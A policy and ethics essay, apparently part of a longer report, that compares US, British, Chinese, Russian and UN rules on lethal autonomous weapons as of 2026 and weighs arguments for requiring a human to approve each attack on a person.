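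A flexible standard makes sense because the directive covers systems ranging from ship defences to jammers that harm nobody, and a single approval rule would suit few of them. But a commander cannot learn from the text how much judgment is enough for a drone that targets people. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, observes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

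### How senior review works

The directive controls new weapons mainly through a two-stage review. Before a weapon enters formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon's method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to other people and objects nearby. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

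The weapon goes through a second review before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research chief. Plans were enough for the first review, but by the second, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it, and shown that engineers can reprogramme it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can understand, and lawyers must have completed their review.

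These officials approve a type of weapon for a type of use and do not review individual attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are several kinds of autonomous weapon, mostly defensive ones. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so an autonomous weapon meant to attack people always needs the review, even if it is meant to guard a base. The directive makes no other special provision for human targets.

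A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the review only if its makers don't intend it to act autonomously in any mode. If US forces bought a guided bomb like the SPICE-250 with a setting that let it attack a substitute target by itself, they would need approval for the bomb even if pilots rarely used the setting. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from those officials approved. The department itself decides what counts as substantial.

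The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The weapon must still meet the standard of human judgment, but the senior officials who would have reviewed it do not check that it does. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department need not report again if the waiver lasts longer than expected. Earlier acts require the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, to send Congress a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

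The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders can therefore hardly judge how demanding the reviewers are.

The directive binds the Pentagon's staff, but the department's leaders can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the department had published no new version by the end of that month, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the *Washington Post*.

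### The proposals in Congress

Concern over these revisions and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic led to a series of bills in June 2026. The most likely to become law was the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. This version would write the directive's phrase into law by requiring the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would also have to allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee went further than the directive by listing what this involves, including human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and records of how it selected targets. The existing review process would also become law. These provisions are largely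 the work of two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted them into the draft.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, Liang reports, and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Its one absolute limit forbids the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For attacks on people, the senators chose the flexible standard instead of a similar ban. They did not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

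The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter text on 5 June. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. The Pentagon would decide most of the rest. The procedures would help to establish who authorised an attack, but would not limit how general the authorisation could be.

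On 23 June Representative Barrett of Michigan proposed a narrower rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would prohibit the use of AI in "offensive lethal force by autonomous weapon systems" without appropriate levels of human judgment. The amendment does not define "offensive", the word that would separate attack from defence. The prohibition might not cover a gun that guards a perimeter and shoots people who approach, because the gun's purpose is defensive. It probably would not cover an interceptor that shoots down missiles either, although the most important difference between the two weapons is that only the gun kills people.

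The amendment also takes its standard from Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation". Even if Congress made the policy law, the Pentagon could still loosen the legal requirements by loosening the directive.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, is the strictest of these proposals. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. The Pentagon would have to name a commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much the AI contributed. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", a more demanding phrase than "appropriate levels". The weapon could not expand its set of targets or area, or extend its time limit, without explicit human authorisation. The bill would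 also narrow the exemption from review for defensive weapons near civilians.

Yet the words "class of engagements" could allow profile approval. A commander might authorise a class of attacks, answer for every one of them, and never approve an attack on a particular person. The bill's rule for lost communications could allow this too. An uncrewed weapon that loses contact must not select and attack targets that an operator has not previously selected, but operators can select "general classes or specific types of targets". That phrase appears to let a drone keep searching for and attacking people in a pre-approved class after its radio link fails. Schiff may not have intended this, and a small change to the wording would prevent it.

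The Senate committee based its text on the Reed and Coons bill rather than on Schiff's stricter wording. In July the House and Senate versions of the defence bill still differed widely. Basumallik and colleagues warned that any final provision on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both, and Liang called the Senate text's passage through Congress uncertain.

### Britain, China and Russia

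The British standard is similar in effect to the American one. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. The second option allows profile approval. The policy rules out weapons without suitable human involvement, but leaves the ministry to judge what is suitable in each case.

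China has taken a position that sounds stricter but may restrict less. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the others. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that take them beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would cover only weapons that few armies would want. It would not cover a drone that selects and kills people by profile but can be stopped after launch.

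Russia argues that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Jurist reports that Russia repeated this view in November 2026 and cited its 2024 working paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia does not deny that the duties of distinction and proportionality apply. But lawyers disagree about what those duties require of a human, so relying on existing law leaves each state to apply its own reading.

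### The UN text

States have negotiated in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 its members told a group of governmental experts to draw up, by consensus, "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts.

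#### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a human has set the target's parameters. Profile approval therefore doesn't stop a weapon from being autonomous, nor does it make the weapon unlawful.

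The draft's firmest rules mostly repeat existing law. States must not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The newer provisions concern "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase close to the British one. To achieve it, states should limit the target types, duration, area and number of a weapon's autonomous attacks. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for instance through machine learning during the operation. A human should assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with "due regard for ethical considerations". The draft also covers command, deactivation and the investigation of incidents.

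None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. One only recommends that states restrict the weapons to "military objects". This might have excluded people as targets, because a soldier is not an object, but the measure's stated purpose is to protect civilians. The ICRC (2026) reviewed a later draft in August and asked states to add an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so it evidently did not think the draft had settled whether people could be targets.

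#### The report of September 2026

The group held the final session of its 2024–2026 mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the report's definition with earlier drafts. The definition kept the three tasks of identifying, selecting and engaging, and the absence of human intervention. It now describes the combination of weapons and other components as "operating together" instead of "functionally integrated".

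The chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. The old wording excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a loose network of sensors, software and weapons might count as one autonomous weapon, and its parts might change from one attack to the next. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. Such reviews could be useful in a war fought with networked drones, where the decisive choice of target may be made on a distant computer.

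The report also describes a weapon that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had stated explicitly that a weapon could qualify even when used only to damage objects. An anti-tank weapon probably still qualifies because it can kill a crew. It is less clear whether an interceptor that only destroys uncrewed drones qualifies, and this may matter if a treaty adopts the definition.

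On the last day, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of several safeguards during about 15 hours of revisions, according to the *Washington Post*, which relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen. According to InternetUA's summary of the story, the revisions removed from the report a requirement that autonomous weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also highlights the loss of human review. The American and Russian delegations had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations reportedly could not keep up with the edits.

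The December draft already contained the words about ethics. It had no express rule on reviewing AI-identified targets and did not use the words "predictable" or "reliable", so negotiators presumably added the rule and both words during 2026. If so, they had been moving the text towards human authorisation until its final day.

The American objections seem odd because Directive 3000.09 contains similar requirements. It requires the Pentagon to follow ethical principles for AI, including reliability, and to test that weapons work as anticipated. The United States may have been willing to accept these standards for itself but not as international commitments, or it may have wanted to avoid endorsing in Geneva what it was about to remove from the directive. Without the text of the new directive, it is difficult to tell which.

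#### A breakthrough or a retreat?

Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, but considers its definition a mixed success that leaves important questions open. The Dutch government also welcomed a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), which counted 128 countries behind the document. That is the convention's full membership, and consensus means only that no member formally objected, not that all 128 governments agree on how these weapons should work.

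The text was still an achievement, because it contained an agreed definition of these weapons, with American and Russian consent. Six months earlier, in March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had written that no international forum had one. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described the text as a first step towards treaty talks.

Magnus Løvold, who writes a disarmament newsletter for Lex International and favours a treaty, called the same report "heavily watered-down". Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

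Both descriptions are fair, but they concern different questions. States made progress towards agreeing what an autonomous weapon is, but they ended the week with less text on whether a human must review its targets than they had at the start. None of the safeguards, kept or cut, was binding, so the cuts did not release any army from a legal duty, but they did remove language that a future treaty could have made binding.

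### The November conference

The members of the convention then had to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty was broad. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that more than 70 states had backed the group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations by 4 September, up from 42 a year earlier. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that negotiations be held on a draft protocol and finish by 2028, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject that month.

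The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate changed during the week. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer included prohibitions and restrictions.

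The conference therefore instructed the expert group to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after drafting it whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, Jurist reports, while seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the campaign for a binding protocol.

The change of verb probably matters less than the other losses. A UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty. The new mandate, however, does not specify a treaty, does not mention prohibitions, and lets any member block the result.

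Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Thöni is right about the consensus rule, but it will still apply in 2028, and nothing in the mandate gives Russia or the United States a reason to change its position.

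Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines that way, in talks that no single state could veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could include a firm rule on human authorisation, but the first states to join would probably be those least likely to break it.

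| Rule | Does it treat human targets separately? | Must a human approve each attack? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only in the review: exemptions for autonomous weapons cover equipment alone | No | Within the Pentagon, which can revise it |
| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Not in its general standard | No, it adopts "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Only if enacted |
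| House committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Leaves this to the Pentagon | No, but the Pentagon must be able to identify who authorised force | Only if enacted |
| Barrett amendment | Covers "offensive lethal force", without mentioning people | No | Only if enacted, and its content would follow the directive |
| Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Only in the review exemptions | No, a commander can answer for a "class of engagements" | Only if enacted |
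| British policy (2022) | No | No, setting parameters beforehand can be enough | As government policy |
| Chinese proposal (2022) | No | No | No |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Possibly, by recommending use only against "military objects" | No | No |
| UN report of September 2026 | No ban on targeting people | No, and negotiators removed human review of AI-identified targets | No |
| Instrument planned for 2027–28 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

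## Why treat human authorisation as an absolute limit?

Governments have mostly chosen standards that let officials judge how much human involvement a weapon needs. An absolute limit removes that discretion by barring any weapon from attacking a person unless a human has approved that person, or a specific group to which the person belongs, as a target. Profile approval, in which the human approves only a description, an area and a period, is not enough, even if the weapon would probably hit an enemy soldier and makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

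Supporters of the limit appeal to responsibility, human dignity, the law of war and the danger that autonomous weapons will spread. These reasons support slightly different rules, and some of the reasons would be weaker if the technology improved.

### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument from responsibility in his article *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, it runs:

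1. An army may kill only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths.
2. If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The designers could not control or fully predict what it would do.
4. The commander did not choose the victim.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
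6. Nobody can justly answer for the death, so armies should not use the weapon.

Sparrow was writing about future machines whose choices would in some sense be their own. For the weapons that exist now, the fourth step is the weakest. An officer who shells a wood without checking who is in it is to blame if a family sheltering there is killed, even though he never chose them as victims. An officer who sends a drone to search a valley for armed figures takes a similar risk with other people's lives. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, argues that every current autonomous weapon is still a tool, and that the person who decides to switch it on is a better candidate for blame than the tool. Even the ICRC, which wants a ban, holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for whether the attack is lawful.

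Sparrow's supporters can reply that this works only for careless officers. Suppose the officer tested the drone, kept to every limit on area and time, and had good reason to trust it, but it killed a child carrying a stick. It would be unfair to blame him as if he had shot her himself. *Warfare* concedes that the argument is most effective when the machine does something its user could not foresee. But a well-made shell can also go astray without anyone being at fault, and few people conclude that armies may not use shells. The first step is therefore too strong if it requires someone to be at fault for every wrongful death. A more plausible version would require somebody to have a duty of care and to answer for neglecting it. An army can meet that requirement by naming the responsible officer beforehand, although whether a court could convict that officer is a separate question.

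The remaining argument is a good reason to ban unpredictable weapons and to keep a named person in charge. An officer is also easier to hold to account if he looked at the victim and approved the attack, because investigators can ask what he saw. But this advantage of target approval does not show that profile approval is always wrong.

### Dignity

Many people think it is wrong for a machine to select and kill a human being, even a lawful target. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called weapons that do this "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", according to Human Rights Watch. Pope Leo XIV warned in May 2026 against delegating decisions over the use of force to machines, according to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026).

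The argument starts from the premise that whoever decides to kill a person, including an enemy, owes them recognition as a person. The second premise is that a process that compares sensor readings with a stored pattern cannot give that recognition. Such a process would treat a man and a cardboard cut-out alike if they produced the same readings. If both premises are true, killing a soldier this way wrongs him, however accurate the process is.

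The obvious objection is that shells and mines do not deliberate either. A gunner twenty kilometres away never sees the people he kills, and killing them with a shell hardly seems more respectful than killing them with an autonomous drone. Supporters can answer that the gunner had a reason for firing at that place at that moment. But an officer who sends a drone into a valley to stop enemy fighters he believes are there also has a reason. Supporters can say that mines are wrong too, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. But they did so mainly because these mines kill civilians indiscriminately, so the ban is not evidence that most governments accept the argument from dignity.

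Sparrow gave a more careful answer in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He argued that the strongest version of the objection works only if the robot itself does the killing. If soldiers do the killing and the robot is only their weapon, whether its use shows disrespect depends on convention. He still thought this was enough to justify a ban. Conventions can matter a great deal, and soldiers who mutilate corpses do wrong even though societies differ over how to treat the dead. But conventions change, so on this account the limit would last only as long as people saw such killings as degrading.

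If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians by mistake than weapons that need human approval, insisting on that approval out of respect for enemy soldiers would mean that more civilians died. Someone who believes torture is wrong even when it would save lives may accept that. Others will find it strange to protect a soldier's dignity if a bystander dies as a result.

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) adds a concern about algorithmic bias. Software trained mostly on pictures of one population may misread another, and a profile such as "man of fighting age" puts everyone who fits it at risk. This is a serious objection to weapons that target people, but unlike the argument from dignity, it would not apply to an unbiased weapon.

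### Surrender, injury and civilian status

A soldier can gain legal protection within seconds, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack before knowing who will trigger it. The weapon's generalised target profile may also miss the soldier's change in status. The ICRC therefore thinks armies should use such weapons only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same from activation to impact. This is rarely true of people. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to seek medical care, which could look like an advance.

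In August 2026 the organisation turned this into treaty language. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting "in all circumstances" the development or use of two kinds of lethal autonomous weapon: those that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". A second proposed rule would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained that restriction, but the draft under discussion in August did not.

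The words "designed or used" mean the prohibition would cover a weapon built to attack vehicles if a soldier loaded it with a profile of a human figure. The trigger clause covers simple devices, like mines, that have no stored profile. The prohibition protects combatants as well as civilians and has no exception for defence, so it would also outlaw an automatic gun that guards a base by shooting intruders.

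The prohibition would still let some people die without individual approval. A weapon that searches for tanks would remain legal because its profile represents a vehicle, even though it may kill the crew. This makes sense legally, since a tank is very likely to remain a lawful target, but it is harder to justify on grounds of dignity, because a matching process has determined the crew's deaths too. A drone used with target approval would also remain legal, because a human selects its target.

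An ICRC official named Gisel told reporters that the organisation wants to prohibit only the two "most unacceptable" categories of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that target people (Al-Monitor, 2026). Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked for the same two prohibitions in a joint appeal in August, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The November conference then omitted prohibitions from its mandate. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a return to the ban on targeting people.

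The main objection is that the argument relies on a prediction about technology. The ICRC writes that a target profile is "unlikely" to account for all the signals that a person is protected, and that nobody can reduce the legal assessments to formulae and code them into a weapon. But modern recognition software learns from examples, as recruits partly do, rather than following handwritten formulae, and it might one day recognise surrender better than a frightened young soldier. States could also make the task easier by agreeing on a surrender signal, such as a radio beacon.

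The best reply is that enemies hack and deceive weapons, which is why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. A fighter might fake surrender to get close, so an army would be tempted to make its drones less likely to treat a surrender as real. Designers also face a dilemma. Simple software is predictable but cannot read context. Software that learns may read context better, but the ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate, and therefore already illegal, if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do.

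This is a strong case against anti-personnel autonomous weapons today, but it does not show that current law forbids all of them or that no future weapon could pass. The ICRC itself presents its prohibition as an addition to existing law.

### Spread to police, armed groups and rulers

Autonomous weapons developed for a disciplined army may spread to other users. They can be fairly cheap, and the ICRC sees few barriers to building them with current technology. In its August paper, the ICRC warns that police and other security forces might use anti-personnel versions, that states and armed groups might modify them to commit abuses, and that criminals and terrorists might obtain them. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog adds that people who can neither build such weapons nor defend themselves against them will suffer most.

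National policy leaves much of this open. In a 2023 review, Human Rights Watch pointed out that the Pentagon's directive does not apply to the CIA, border control or the police. The directive also allows exports of autonomous weapons, over which the United States then loses exclusive control.

The most worrying buyer may be a ruler who wants to use force against his own people. Until now, such a ruler has needed many soldiers willing to shoot demonstrators, and soldiers sometimes refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. With autonomous weapons, a few loyal officers and technicians could approve a target profile and send out a thousand drones. If a human had to approve each target, the ruler would again need many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse.

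But a treaty will not deter a gang or a ruler prepared to massacre demonstrators. They could also use remotely piloted drones, which the limit allows. A ban can still restrict the factories, exports and research that would otherwise make reliable weapons easy to buy. It would probably do little to stop someone from improvising a drone that chases human shapes. *Warfare* notes that driverless cars and autonomous weapons rely on very similar computer vision, so much of the technology will spread anyway. A ban has a better chance of preventing mass production of tested weapons, which a ruler would need to replace an army.

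This reason therefore supports a ban on making the weapons more strongly than it supports a rule about using them. An army could build drones that attack people by profile, promise to have a human approve each target, and keep the promise. But a thief, a foreign customer or a later government could still switch off the approval step. The ICRC's wording addresses this better than a rule about use because it also prohibits development.

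### What if machines make fewer mistakes?

The most serious argument against an absolute limit is that it could lead to the deaths of innocent people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made this case at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Human soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge and confusion, none of which a robot feels. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain, whereas a soldier might shoot first because waiting could get him killed. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it can report what it and the soldiers around it have done.

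Soldiers' attitudes give this argument some support. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of US soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. It also quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robots in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

Suppose that strikes approved by humans kill the wrong person 4 times in 100, and strikes by an autonomous drone do so once in 100. Over a thousand strikes, humans would wrongly kill forty people and the drone ten. An absolute limit would then result in thirty more wrongful deaths, and the victims' families would take little comfort in knowing that a human had approved each attack.

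Some later defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to fairness rather than the total number of deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the moral test for a weapon is whether it distributes risk fairly among the people it endangers. They think some autonomous weapons could meet that test, and that governments would have a duty to regulate their design and manufacture. On their view, an occasional death for which nobody is to blame does not make a weapon impermissible, any more than it does a well-regulated bridge or aircraft.

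In an August advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) replies that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes. This is a useful warning against assuming that better technology leads to more careful wars, but it is weak evidence against Arkin because it does not compare autonomous weapons with weapons that need human approval. Commanders decide how many buildings to bomb and how much civilian harm to accept, and a more accurate weapon will not change a decision to accept a lot of harm.

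A better reply is that the limit still allows an army to use accurate software, provided a human approves each attack. An army could permit a strike only when the drone identifies a target and an officer approves it. If the drone alone would wrongly kill ten people in a thousand strikes and the officer prevents three of those deaths, seven people die. As long as the officer can only reject targets that the drone proposes, adding him cannot increase the number of people killed by mistaken identification, unless the delay causes errors. The relevant comparison is therefore between the robot alone and the robot with a human who can veto its strikes, rather than between a calm robot and a frightened soldier.

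The objection is still strong when approval is slow or impossible. A street that was empty when the drone found its target may have children in it by the time an officer has decided and the missile arrives. The drone may also lose its link and abandon an attack that would have stopped a massacre. Or a commander who cannot use a drone that searches for targets may shell a whole wood instead, which the limit does not forbid. If officers approve whatever the software proposes, their veto will save few lives, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do this.

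Counting errors per strike can also mislead if the weapon makes strikes more frequent. In the example above, the autonomous drone would kill more people by mistake than human-approved strikes if the army used it more than four times as often. According to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the UN and the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons may make war seem less risky and so lower the threshold for starting one. Software errors can also spread more widely than human errors usually do. If one soldier mistakes a crutch for a rifle, the soldier next to him may not, but ten thousand drones with the same software probably all will.

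Arkin's case is therefore plausible but conditional. Nobody can rule out a weapon that spares more civilians than any system of human approval, and supporters of the limit should admit that, if such a weapon existed, the limit would lead to more civilian deaths.

### Which reasons would survive a perfectly accurate machine?

Suppose a weapon works so well that every person it attacks is a lawful target at the moment of impact. It recognises every surrender and disabling wound, and it breaks off the attack if civilians would suffer excessive harm.

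With perfect accuracy, most of the responsibility argument would disappear. There would be no wrongful deaths to explain, and a commander could predict that the weapon would stay within the law, so he could fairly be held responsible for what it did. The practical legal argument would also fail, because it assumed that profiles cannot reliably track a person's status. One legal claim would remain, the ICRC's view that the law requires humans, not machines, to make the legal assessment. If that reading is right, even perfect accuracy would not satisfy current law. States could then amend the law, however, and it is not obvious why they should keep a requirement that no longer protected anybody.

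The argument from dignity would still hold, because it does not depend on mistakes. It is the only one of the four arguments that could justify a limit with no exceptions at any level of performance, but it is also the most disputed.

The argument from spread would also still hold, and might even be stronger. The imaginary weapon identifies lawful targets accurately because its makers designed it to. A ruler could retrain the same technology to recognise opposition leaders' faces just as accurately. Better recognition therefore makes a weapon more dangerous when its user doesn't want to obey the law, even though it makes the weapon safer when the user does. This argument is still provisional in a different sense, because it depends on who can get the weapons and whether a ban would keep them away, not on how well the weapons work.

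Someone who rejects the argument from dignity thus has no reason to make the absolute limit permanent, but may have good reasons to treat it as absolute for now.

### The case for a fixed rule

Even someone who cares only about consequences may have reason to prefer an absolute rule to judging each weapon or attack by its likely results. The officers and manufacturers making those judgments have limited information, little time and often a strong interest in the answer. A rule that is wrong in a few cases can produce better results overall if people trying to identify those cases would often get them wrong.

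#### Checking whether people obey it

A fixed rule is easier to check than a flexible one. If a rule requires human approval of the target, an investigator can ask for the name of the person who approved it, whereas a directive that requires "appropriate" human judgment forces the investigator to argue about what was appropriate.

A fixed rule makes violations easier to define, but it works much better inside an army than between armies, because foreign governments could still find violations hard to detect. If a foreign inspector finds software in a drone that recognises human figures, that does not prove a breach, because a drone used with target approval needs similar software to keep following the person its operator selected. The breach may consist only of a changed setting, or of an officer in a distant control room who stopped checking the targets.

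#### Commercial pressure

If a company promises not to supply autonomous weapons until its technology is reliable enough, it has to reconsider the promise with every new product. Its engineers may be honest, but its managers want the contract and know that a competitor may declare itself ready first. Anthropic based its limit partly on the unreliability of current models, which gave the Pentagon a reason to raise the question again with each better model. A company that refuses to supply these weapons regardless of test results can avoid reopening the question.

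A fixed rule cannot keep the company that adopts it from losing a customer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. To resist commercial pressure across an industry, the rule has to bind competitors too, which requires a law or a treaty.

#### Gradual exceptions

An army might first permit autonomous attacks on people in a fenced border strip where no civilian may go. Next it might permit them in an evacuated village, and later in a village that most people have left. Each step looks small and may have a reasonable justification, but the last would have seemed unacceptable at the start. The ICRC already sees armed forces widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons. A rule against any autonomous attack on people would stop this at a point everyone can recognise.

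The history of landmines provides some evidence for an absolute limit. According to the ICRC, states first tried restrictions and precautions for anti-personnel mines, then banned the mines completely when these proved inadequate. By then, mines had maimed or killed many civilians. The ICRC prefers the example of blinding laser weapons, which states prohibited before they were widely used. It traces the practice of early bans to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets.

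These precedents show that states can agree on a fixed rule early, but not that one would work equally well here. Armies could do without blinding lasers fairly easily, whereas many now regard autonomy as essential to winning a war with drones.

### What the rule would cost

The rule would sometimes protect an enemy and harm the army that obeys it. A small garrison about to be overrun at night could not set its guns to fire at attackers automatically, even if there were no civilians for miles. Drones that lost contact with their operators would have to let unapproved human targets go, and an opponent that didn't follow the rule would gain an advantage.

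If the technology became good enough, the rule would also lead to avoidable civilian deaths, for the reasons Arkin gives. Its supporters would have few chances to notice, because nobody would have used the better weapon in war and there would be no record of the people it might have spared. *Warfare* cautions more generally that it is difficult to regulate a technology that does not exist yet or may look very different in five years.

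One way to reduce this cost is to make the rule absolute for officers and suppliers but let legislatures or treaty members revise it. An officer who thought a particular drone was reliable could not make an exception for it. A legislature could change the rule after public tests, under realistic deception, had shown that the weapon spared more people when it acted alone than when a human could veto its attacks. The legislature would also have to consider whether the weapon would spread. This arrangement keeps most of the benefits of a fixed rule, because the people with the strongest interest in an exception could not grant one. It will not satisfy someone who opposes killing without human authorisation on grounds of dignity, since no test result could answer that objection.

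### Public opinion

A rule with these drawbacks needs public support to last. Public opinion also has a small place in the law of war, because the Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian treaties, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". The best recent evidence on public opinion comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan.

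Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is the midpoint. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also said, on a similar scale, how far they agreed that a machine must never decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control. The average scores in five of the countries were:

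| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |

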